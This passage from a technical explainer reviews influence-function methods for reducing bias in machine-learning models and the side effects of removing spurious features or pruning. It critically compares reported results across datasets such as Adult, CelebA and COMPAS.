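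If all the examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every estimate by about the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Ordinary influence functions can then identify the right examples even when their estimates of the effect's size are wrong. But when Rubinstein and Hopkins removed various sets of cat and dog pictures, the ordinary estimates did not rank the sets correctly by their effect.

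### The Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife

The infinitesimal jackknife is a statistical name for the first-order approximation in the derivation above. Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, use it to edit a finished model without retraining:

1. Measure the gap between groups on a validation set, and compute its gradient ∇M.
2. Approximate H⁻¹∇M. The method does this only once, however many training examples there are.
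3. Multiply the result by each training example's gradient to get the example's influence on the gap.
4. Rank the examples that widen the gap, from most to least harmful.
5. For various numbers k, shift the parameters by the estimated effect of removing the top k, and keep the version with the smallest gap on the validation set.

Removing a limited number k of harmful examples worked better than removing all of them, because the approximation gets worse as more examples are removed. If the approximation were exact, removing every harmful example would narrow the gap most.

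The researchers report these reductions in the gap in positive predictions on test data:

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above a threshold | Men and women | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Coverage | Public health insurance | Black and white people | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Comments that mention Muslims and other comments | 0.17 | 0.03 |

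The Adult result goes far beyond removing amplification. About 31% of men and 11% of women in that dataset have incomes above the threshold, a gap of 0.20. The original model's gap of 0.18 was already slightly smaller than the dataset's, so it had no group-level amplification to remove.

Sattigeri and colleagues report accuracy for Adult and Coverage only in graphs. For CivilComments they report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments. They tested two language models, BERT and T5, and in some versions trained only a few "trigger tokens" that they added to each comment.

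| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, linear final layer | 0.246 | 0.011 | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| BERT, several final layers | 0.261 | 0.008 | 59.3% | 58.6% |
| BERT, four trigger tokens | 0.268 | 0.042 | 57.5% | 55.2% |
| T5, four trigger tokens | 0.170 | 0.008 | 59.9% | 55.2% |
| T5, ten trigger tokens | 0.158 | 0.004 | 59.3% | 54.9% |

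None of the paper's detailed results matches the reported fall from 0.17 to 0.03, though several are better. The loss of accuracy is also larger than it looks. A model that never predicts "toxic" has a balanced accuracy of 50% and no gap. T5 with four trigger tokens started 9.9 points above that level and ended 5.2 points above, so it lost nearly half of its advantage over such a model. Its gap may have shrunk partly because its predictions got worse.

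The comparison with a simpler method, adding the gap to the training loss as a penalty, is also uncertain. With this penalty, BERT with a linear final layer had a gap of 0.185 in the main results but 0.071 in the appendix, for what appears to be the same penalty strength. Both figures are well above 0.011.

It's not clear that the edited model resembles one trained without the harmful examples. The method tunes the size of the parameter shift on the validation set, choosing from seven values between 0.01 and 10. Sattigeri and colleagues do this because their approximation recovers the Hessian only up to a scale factor, but the tuning also lets the method move the parameters further than removing the examples would. They don't report the gap for a model retrained without those examples.

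### Fast Model Debias

*Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures bias differently, as the average absolute change in the predicted probability when a sensitive attribute, such as gender, is changed and everything else about a case stays the same. The method computes each training example's influence on this bias, then "unlearns" the examples that increase it most by shifting the parameters by H⁻¹gₖ for each. A second version replaces each of these examples with a copy that has a different value of the attribute.

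The version behind the paper's main results uses no training examples. It takes a small external set of cases, pairs each with a counterpart that has the other attribute, and shifts the parameters by the difference between their gradients. The researchers compared all three versions on handwritten digits whose colour usually gave away the answer:

| Version | Accuracy | Bias | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
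| Original model | 65.2% | 0.374 | – |
| Unlearn harmful training examples | 90.7% | 0.118 | 36.9 seconds |
| Replace them with altered copies | 91.2% | 0.102 | 39.6 seconds |
| Use external pairs | 90.4% | 0.105 | 0.06 seconds |

External pairs worked almost as well and took far less time. But they came from the test set, so the comparison is fair only if Chen and colleagues excluded those cases when scoring the models.

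In a related test, a classifier had to tell 3 from 8 when colour matched the digit in 95% of training images. Unlearning 50 examples raised accuracy by 25.7 points. Training without those 50 images could hardly have this effect, because colour would still match the digit in about 95% of the thousands that remain. The paper's formula may explain the result. It uses the average Hessian but omits the division by n that Zhu and Cangelosi include, so, taken literally, it moves the parameters n times as far as removing the examples would. The method may therefore correct the model well without accurately estimating what it would have learned from cleaner data.

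On the CelebA portraits, accuracy at recognising blond hair rose from 47.4% to 87.2% for the group with the lowest accuracy, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.4%. No one can change only the gender of a person in a photograph, so the researchers paired each portrait with the most similar one of the other gender. The correction took about three minutes, while three methods that retrain the network took between 7 and 19 hours.

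The benefit was less obvious on Adult. Gender bias started at only 0.0195, and reducing it to 0.0005 lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.9%. A rival method, SenSeI, reached a higher accuracy of 83.9% with slightly more bias (0.0016), although Chen and colleagues describe their own results on Adult as the best in both accuracy and bias.

### IFFair

*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions only to choose new weights for the training examples, and then retrains the model. It estimates how removing each example would change the total loss in the disadvantaged group and in the privileged group.

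One version finds the examples whose removal would help the disadvantaged group and hurt the privileged one, and gives them all the same reduced weight. The other version sets a separate weight for each example whose removal would help the disadvantaged group more than the privileged one, or hurt it less. It removes as little total weight as possible while achieving a chosen share of the estimated fairness gain and meeting a similar condition on the overall loss.

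Yang and colleagues tested both versions on seven datasets with four fairness measures, which makes 28 combinations. With logistic regression, separate weights cut the unfairness by more than half in 19 of them, and a shared weight did so in 17. They report no combination in which unfairness increased. They also tested separate weights on a small neural network:

| Dataset | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
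|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.135 | 0.040 | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| Law school | 0.039 | 0.029 | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Adult | 0.193 | 0.173 | 84.2% | 84.1% |
| COMPAS | 0.160 | 0.084 | 62.0% | 61.7% |
| Communities and crime | 0.432 | 0.382 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Medical expenditure | 0.116 | 0.071 | 85.2% | 85.2% |

On the seventh dataset, about bank customers, the gap was below 0.01 both before and after.

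The gap on Adult fell by only 0.02 here, compared with 0.17 for the Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife. The networks and selection rules differ, and IFFair limits the loss of accuracy. Still, the difference is consistent with the suspicion that a tuned parameter shift can reduce the gap much more than a real change in the training data.

IFFair's gains in accuracy with logistic regression may come from a shift in the scores relative to the threshold. On the law school data, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 77.8%, but the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.866 to 0.825. The reweighted model ranked people less well, so such a shift probably explains the gain there. The original logistic model's threshold was probably badly placed, since the neural network was already right in 90.6% of cases on the same data. Moving the threshold might have achieved more than reweighting did.

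### Changing a feature inside an example

Removing an example also removes whatever was useful in it. If a photograph of a woman at an indoor easel is removed, the model loses some evidence that indoor scenes go with painting, but also some evidence that brushes go with painting. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, estimate the effect of changing one aspect of a training example while keeping the rest. This combines the two approaches by correcting a feature's role only in selected examples.

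The predicted effect of replacing example k with an altered version is

∇Mᵀ H⁻¹ (gₖ − g̃ₖ)

where g̃ₖ is the gradient for the altered version. Changing a label is easy. Changing a feature or a person's group is harder, because other features normally change with it. Yao and Liu train a generative network to turn, for example, a female applicant's record into a plausible male one. They then give the new record the label that the original model predicts for it, which risks copying that model's bias into the corrected data.

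They tested the method by altering the examples with the highest estimated influence and retraining the model. Changing labels greatly improved fairness on COMPAS, Adult and CelebA, but not on synthetic data with clean labels. It worked better on the synthetic data after they added errors to the labels, which suggests that wrong labels cause part of the unfairness in the real datasets. Changing the group helped in most cases, particularly with the gap in positive predictions. Removing examples sometimes worked poorly on the synthetic data, which had only 1,000 cases.

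Yao and Liu also compared their estimates with the actual change in the gap on COMPAS and found a roughly linear relationship. This is direct evidence that influence functions can predict changes in a fairness measure, though on a small tabular dataset and not in a deep network.

### Do the estimates match retraining in deep networks?

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss where the Hessian is invertible. Training of deep networks usually stops before that, and the loss can curve downwards in some directions. Zhu and Cangelosi describe a common remedy, which is to replace the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvature and add a small constant to its diagonal. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so practical methods approximate H⁻¹ times a vector without storing the matrix.

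Zhu and Cangelosi tested the estimates against retraining. They used 100 random subsets, each with half of the training images, and compared the output of a network trained on each subset with the output that the influence scores predicted. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two for 2,000 test images and averaged it:

| Network | Images | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 0.50 |
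| Small convolutional network | Clothing | 0.47 |
| ResNet50 | Flowers | 0.46 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Food | 0.43 |

These correlations show that the estimates are informative but often rank subsets in the wrong order. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects, so it can't show whether a parameter shift of H⁻¹gₖ is too large or too small. The test used predictions for single images, and the estimates could be more or less accurate for a gap between groups.

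Finding bad examples is easier. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the handwritten digits by each image's influence on its own loss. This influence tends to be strong when a model has to adjust to fit a wrong label. They judged 16 of the top 20 images to be mislabelled or ambiguous.

Sattigeri et al. checked their method in small networks with hidden layers of five units, and their estimates closely matched those from an exact inverse Hessian. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the estimates agree with retraining. Chen et al. and Yang et al. avoid much of the difficulty by working only with a network's last layer, which behaves like logistic regression. On the coloured digits, Chen et al.'s correction gave an accuracy of 71.2% when applied to one layer, 74.2% with two and 61.5% with three.

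### When to remove examples and when to remove features

Access to data and labels rules out some options:

| Method | Training data | Group information | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature removal | To choose features, though validation data can help | None | No |
| Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife | Needed | Labels for the validation set | No |
| Fast Model Debias, external pairs | Not needed | Pairs that differ in the attribute | No |
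| IFFair | Needed | Labels for the training set | Yes |
| Changing features or labels | Needed | Labels for the validation set, and for training examples if the group changes | Yes |

Removing or correcting training examples makes sense when particular examples are wrong, for instance because annotators labelled one group more harshly. It makes less sense when the data are sound but training gives features the wrong weights. In the synthetic data of Leino and colleagues, every example comes from the correct distribution, and bias amplification (B) was larger with smaller training sets, so removing examples could easily make it worse.

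Influence functions are also badly suited to finding that kind of fault. They estimate how the minimum of the loss would move if the data changed. If SGD stops while the intercept is still far from its best value, the error comes from the distance between the model and the minimum, and no training example causes it. Centring the features or training for longer addresses the cause.

When wrong labels seem likely, inspecting the highest-ranked examples by hand is an easy first step. If many are mislabeled, the safest correction is to fix the labels and retrain. If they look normal, it helps to retrain once without them and once without an equal number of random examples. Only a clearly smaller gap in the first model would show that the highest-ranked examples mattered.

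## Checking for side effects

Removing a feature can bring B closer to zero and still do damage that B doesn't measure. Accuracy may fall for one group while it rises for another, or the model may rely more on another misleading feature. This can happen even when the removed feature contained no information of its own.

### A redundant feature that helps

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) demonstrates this with a regression that has a single training example. The quantity to predict is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a constant. Since z₁ and z₂ determine s, s adds no information. In the training example, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

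Many sets of weights fit this example perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, that set puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, so its sum of squares is 4. With s, a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s also fits, and the sum of squares is only 2.

The model with s therefore predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. In effect it gives z₂ a weight of α, while the model without s gives it a weight of 0. The true weight is 2, so removing s makes predictions worse when

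|α − 2| < 2

or in other words when α is between 0 and 4. If α = 3, a new case with z₂ = 1 has an error of 1 with s and 2 without it. If α = 5, the error is 3 with s and 2 without it, and removal helps. The training example contains no information about z₂, so both models are in effect guessing its weight.

### One group gains and another loses

With a third feature, the same removal can help one group and hurt another. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, with one training example in which only z₁ differs from zero. Replacing s by its formula gives these weights:

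| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model with s | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Model without s | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Removing s hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂, because the model had that weight exactly right. It helps a group whose members differ mainly in z₃, where the error in the weight falls from 4 to 2. (The paper's text has the two groups the wrong way round, but its numbers give this result.)

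Khani and Liang also prove a general condition for linear regression with noise-free data and fewer examples than features. Training sets the weight on s using only the directions in which the training examples vary. Each group has a best weight on s, which is the one that fits that group best in the remaining directions. Removing s raises a group's error if the trained weight has the same sign as the group's best weight and is less than twice its size. In the two-feature example, the trained weight is 1 and the best weight is 2/α, so α must again be between 0 and 4. The best weight depends on how a group's features vary, so the condition can hold for one group and fail for another.

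### Why balanced data don't settle the matter

A common precaution is to collect data in which the spurious feature, s, is equally common in every class. Khani and Liang prove that this balance doesn't determine whether removing s will help, because the classifier's weight on s also depends on the other features.

In their example, y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The two training examples are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Both have s = 1, but y is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so s doesn't help tell them apart. The model still gives s a weight of 1/3, because this keeps the sum of squared weights smaller.

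The table compares two pairs of test cases, the first from the paper and the second added here. In both pairs, s and y have the same values as in training.

| Test cases | Average squared error with s | Average squared error without s |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0, 1, −2) and (−1, 1, 1, −2) | 0.44 | 1.00 |

Removal nearly halves the error on the first pair and more than doubles it on the second.

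Removing one spurious feature can also make the model rely more on another. Suppose y is again 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and there are two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. With one training example where only z₁ is nonzero, the model gives z₁, s₁ and s₂ a weight of 2/3 each. After retraining without s₂, the weight on s₁ rises to 1. The implied weight on z₂ moves from −2 to −3, further from its true value of 2.

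### What happened in real data

Khani and Liang tested removing spurious features on portraits, comments and digits, with 500 or 1,000 labelled training examples and 50 runs per experiment. On the CelebA portraits, a small network predicted whether a person wore lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether they wore earrings. The last column shows their proposed remedy, robust self-training.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with the feature | Accuracy without it | Accuracy after self-training |
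|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

A fall of one point in the average hides a gain of 26 points for one group and a loss of 11 for another.

The paper doesn't report amplification, but these figures are enough to calculate it. Removal slightly increased class-level amplification, B, from about 3.2 to 4.0 points. In the true labels, lipstick is 47 points more common among people with earrings than among people without them. This gap was 52 points in the original predictions and about 35 after removal, so removal ended the group-level amplification but made the gap smaller than it is in the true labels.

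In the digit experiment, each image showed two handwritten digits side by side. The network had to name the left one, and the right one matched it 90% of the time. When the researchers removed the right digit's label, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 64.1% on mismatched pairs and fell from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching ones. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.1%.

In toxic comment classification, removing 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0% but made accuracy much more even across the terms. The largest gap shrank from 70.1 to 28.4 points for toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points for harmless ones. Part of this improvement came from lower accuracy on some comments. For comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless ones but fell by 40 points on toxic ones.

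The experiments also gave some support to the result about two spurious features. When the portrait model lost hair colour as an input but kept earrings, accuracy for people with only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

### Robust self-training

The remedy requires unlabelled examples in which the spurious feature is still available:

1. Train a model on the labelled data with the spurious feature included.
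2. Use it to label the unlabelled examples.
3. Train a second model, without the spurious feature, on both sets.

In the two-feature regression, the second model can learn a weight of α for z₂ from the added labels. Khani and Liang prove that in their linear setting, with enough unlabelled data, it makes the same predictions as the first model. It no longer uses s, so changing s alone can't alter its predictions. In the portrait experiment, the first model's accuracy dropped to 66.7% when s took the worst possible value for each person.

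The proof also implies that a perfect copy would keep the first model's mistakes about particular groups. In practice the copy was imperfect. On the portraits, self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy, but each group's accuracy stayed close to its level in the model without the feature.

It recovered only about half of the loss on toxic comments (89.6%). Khani and Liang say this is because whether a comment is toxic can depend on which group it mentions, and because annotators had labelled some harmless comments as toxic.

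### Retraining and zeroing are different operations

Khani and Liang retrain the model after removing a feature, whereas the feature parity and experts methods set weights to zero without retraining. In the two-feature regression, setting the weight on s to zero leaves a weight of 1 on z₁, so the model predicts 1 for the training example, whose true value is 2. Retraining would raise the weight on z₁ to 2 and fit the example again.

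The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to zeroing. Zeroing s₂ in the last regression would leave the weight on s₁ at 2/3, so it avoids the shift towards another spurious feature, but no other weight makes up for what the removed feature contributed. Methods that suppress units and then retrain the final layer are closer to the theorem's setting, and the retraining can shift weight to another spurious feature.

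### Reducing one direction and raising the other

A correction for one direction of group-level amplification can worsen amplification in the other. Wang and Russakovsky covered the people in MS-COCO photographs, either with visual noise or completely, and trained networks to predict both the objects and the person's gender. The table gives averages in percentage points over five runs per condition, with 95% intervals.

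| People in the pictures | Gender's influence on objects (A→T) | Objects' influence on gender (T→A) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.09 ± 0.17 | 2.67 ± 1.27 |
| Covered with noise | −0.42 ± 0.14 | 4.25 ± 0.89 |
| Completely covered | −0.51 ± 0.19 | 4.91 ± 0.92 |

When less of the person is visible, the network has fewer gender cues that could skew its object predictions, and it has to infer gender from the objects instead. For keyboards, completely covering the person raised the T→A score from 1.6 points to 31.2.

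The intervals for complete covering and noise overlap in both directions, so five runs can't establish that complete covering has a stronger effect than noise. For T→A, the intervals for visible people and noise also overlap, and those for visible and completely covered people are only narrowly separated.

The captioning model Equalizer has a similar problem, as its DBAC scores showed earlier. In one of Wang and Russakovsky's examples, an ordinary model described a man at a market selling bananas. Equalizer corrected the gender but described a woman in a red dress holding an umbrella.

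### Evidence from pruning

Engineers often prune networks by deleting weights, units or whole layers to save memory and time. According to *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), Hooker and colleagues found early on that pruned image classifiers can keep their overall accuracy while most of the loss in accuracy is on a few classes and unusual examples. Iofinova and colleagues later found that moderate pruning need not increase bias, but that gaps appear for particular groups when pruning is heavy.

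The clearest recent result comes from speech recognition. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed the top layers of a 32-layer speech encoder, then retrained the component that connects it to a language model. They measured the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words spoken.

| Layers removed | All speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap between Black and Asian speakers |
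|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 28.1 | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 37.6 | 51.0 | 26.5 | 24.5 |

Removing two layers slightly improved the overall error rate but raised it by 0.9 points for Black speakers, who already had the highest rate. This increase has a p-value of 0.009, but it is one of seven group comparisons and each system was trained only once, so it is less certain than the much larger widening of the gap after eight layers were removed. Removing eight layers barely changed the ratio between the two groups' error rates, though, because both rates nearly doubled. On a second dataset, Common Voice, ratios between accents also stayed roughly stable.

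Extra training of the language model did not even out the damage. With ten layers removed, it recovered 8.0 points for Asian speakers and 3.3 for Black speakers. The experiment by Kolluri and colleagues shows that an average can hide harm to a group. But they chose layers by position, not influence, so experts might not cause the same harm.

A test closer to zeroing individual features is that of Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*. They zeroed up to 40 units in finished language models, without retraining. They chose the units whose activity changed most when a prompt mentioned a different group, such as Muslims instead of Christians. One model kept 99.5% of its general ability on average, but its stereotype scores for religion moved in both directions:

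| Units removed | Questions without enough information | Questions with enough information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |

Martra and colleagues blame their ranking, which ignores the direction of a unit's effect and so mixes units that strengthen a stereotype with units that weaken it. The 2019 methods use influence, which has a sign, so they avoid this mistake.

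Removing units can also help the worst-off group if the network has been trained for it. *FairDropout* (2025) describes a way to train a network so that certain units memorise individual examples. Dropping those units after training raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from about 45% to about 80%.

### What to check after a removal

Each check compares the reduced model with the original, under the same conditions as the earlier comparison with a new threshold.

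Removing features can fail by moving B further from zero, as in the lipstick example. It can also fail by changing B's sign, since a move from +5 points to −5 only replaces over-prediction with under-prediction. False positives and false negatives can cancel in B, so they also need separate checks.

Removal has failed if it reduces group-level amplification in one direction (A→T or T→A) but increases it in the other. Scores for individual labels can show an increase that the average hides, like the one for keyboards.

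Measuring error for each combination of group and class shows whether accuracy has fallen for one combination while the average has hardly moved. Small combinations need plenty of test cases for a precise estimate. For example, a test set of 10,000 would include about 340 people with earrings only, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±5 points at an accuracy of 59%.

**Probability calibration.** When a well-calibrated model gives cases a 0.8 probability of belonging to class 1, about 80% of them do. Zeroing weights changes the scores without refitting them, so the model can lose its calibration. In a typical failure, only 60% of these cases in one group belong to class 1. The average-probability check can miss this if another group has the opposite error.

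A related failure is answering confidently when the evidence supports no answer. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested models on questions whose correct answer was always "unknown". Pruning 70% of the weights in Gemma-2-9b cut its "unknown" answers from 92.9% to 33.7%. Its stereotyped answers rose to 33.2%, about what random guessing among three options would produce, so the model had mostly lost the ability to recognise missing information. Pruning half the weights in Mistral-7B raised its stereotyped answers from 28.2% to 51.9%, which is above chance, but worsened its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by only 3.5%.

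Each of several training runs should repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of features. For zeroing, the change within each run is the most useful figure, because the original and reduced models share the same training. If the change is positive in some runs and negative in others, or its interval includes zero, the benefit may be due to chance.

**Data from a shifted distribution.** The test data should differ from the selection data in a way that is likely to occur in use, such as coming from a new source of photographs. The removal fails this check if the improvement shrinks or reverses. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, asked a language model how much to offer sellers whose names suggested they were Black or white. The model suggested lower prices for Black-associated names, by an average of 0.59 standard deviations. Removing units chosen on the same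 prompt left a gap of 0.07 in the other direction. Removing units chosen on prompts about other products left a gap of 0.20, and removing units chosen in other settings, such as finance, left 0.37. A removal that passes every other check may therefore need repeating, with new data, for each setting in which people use the model.
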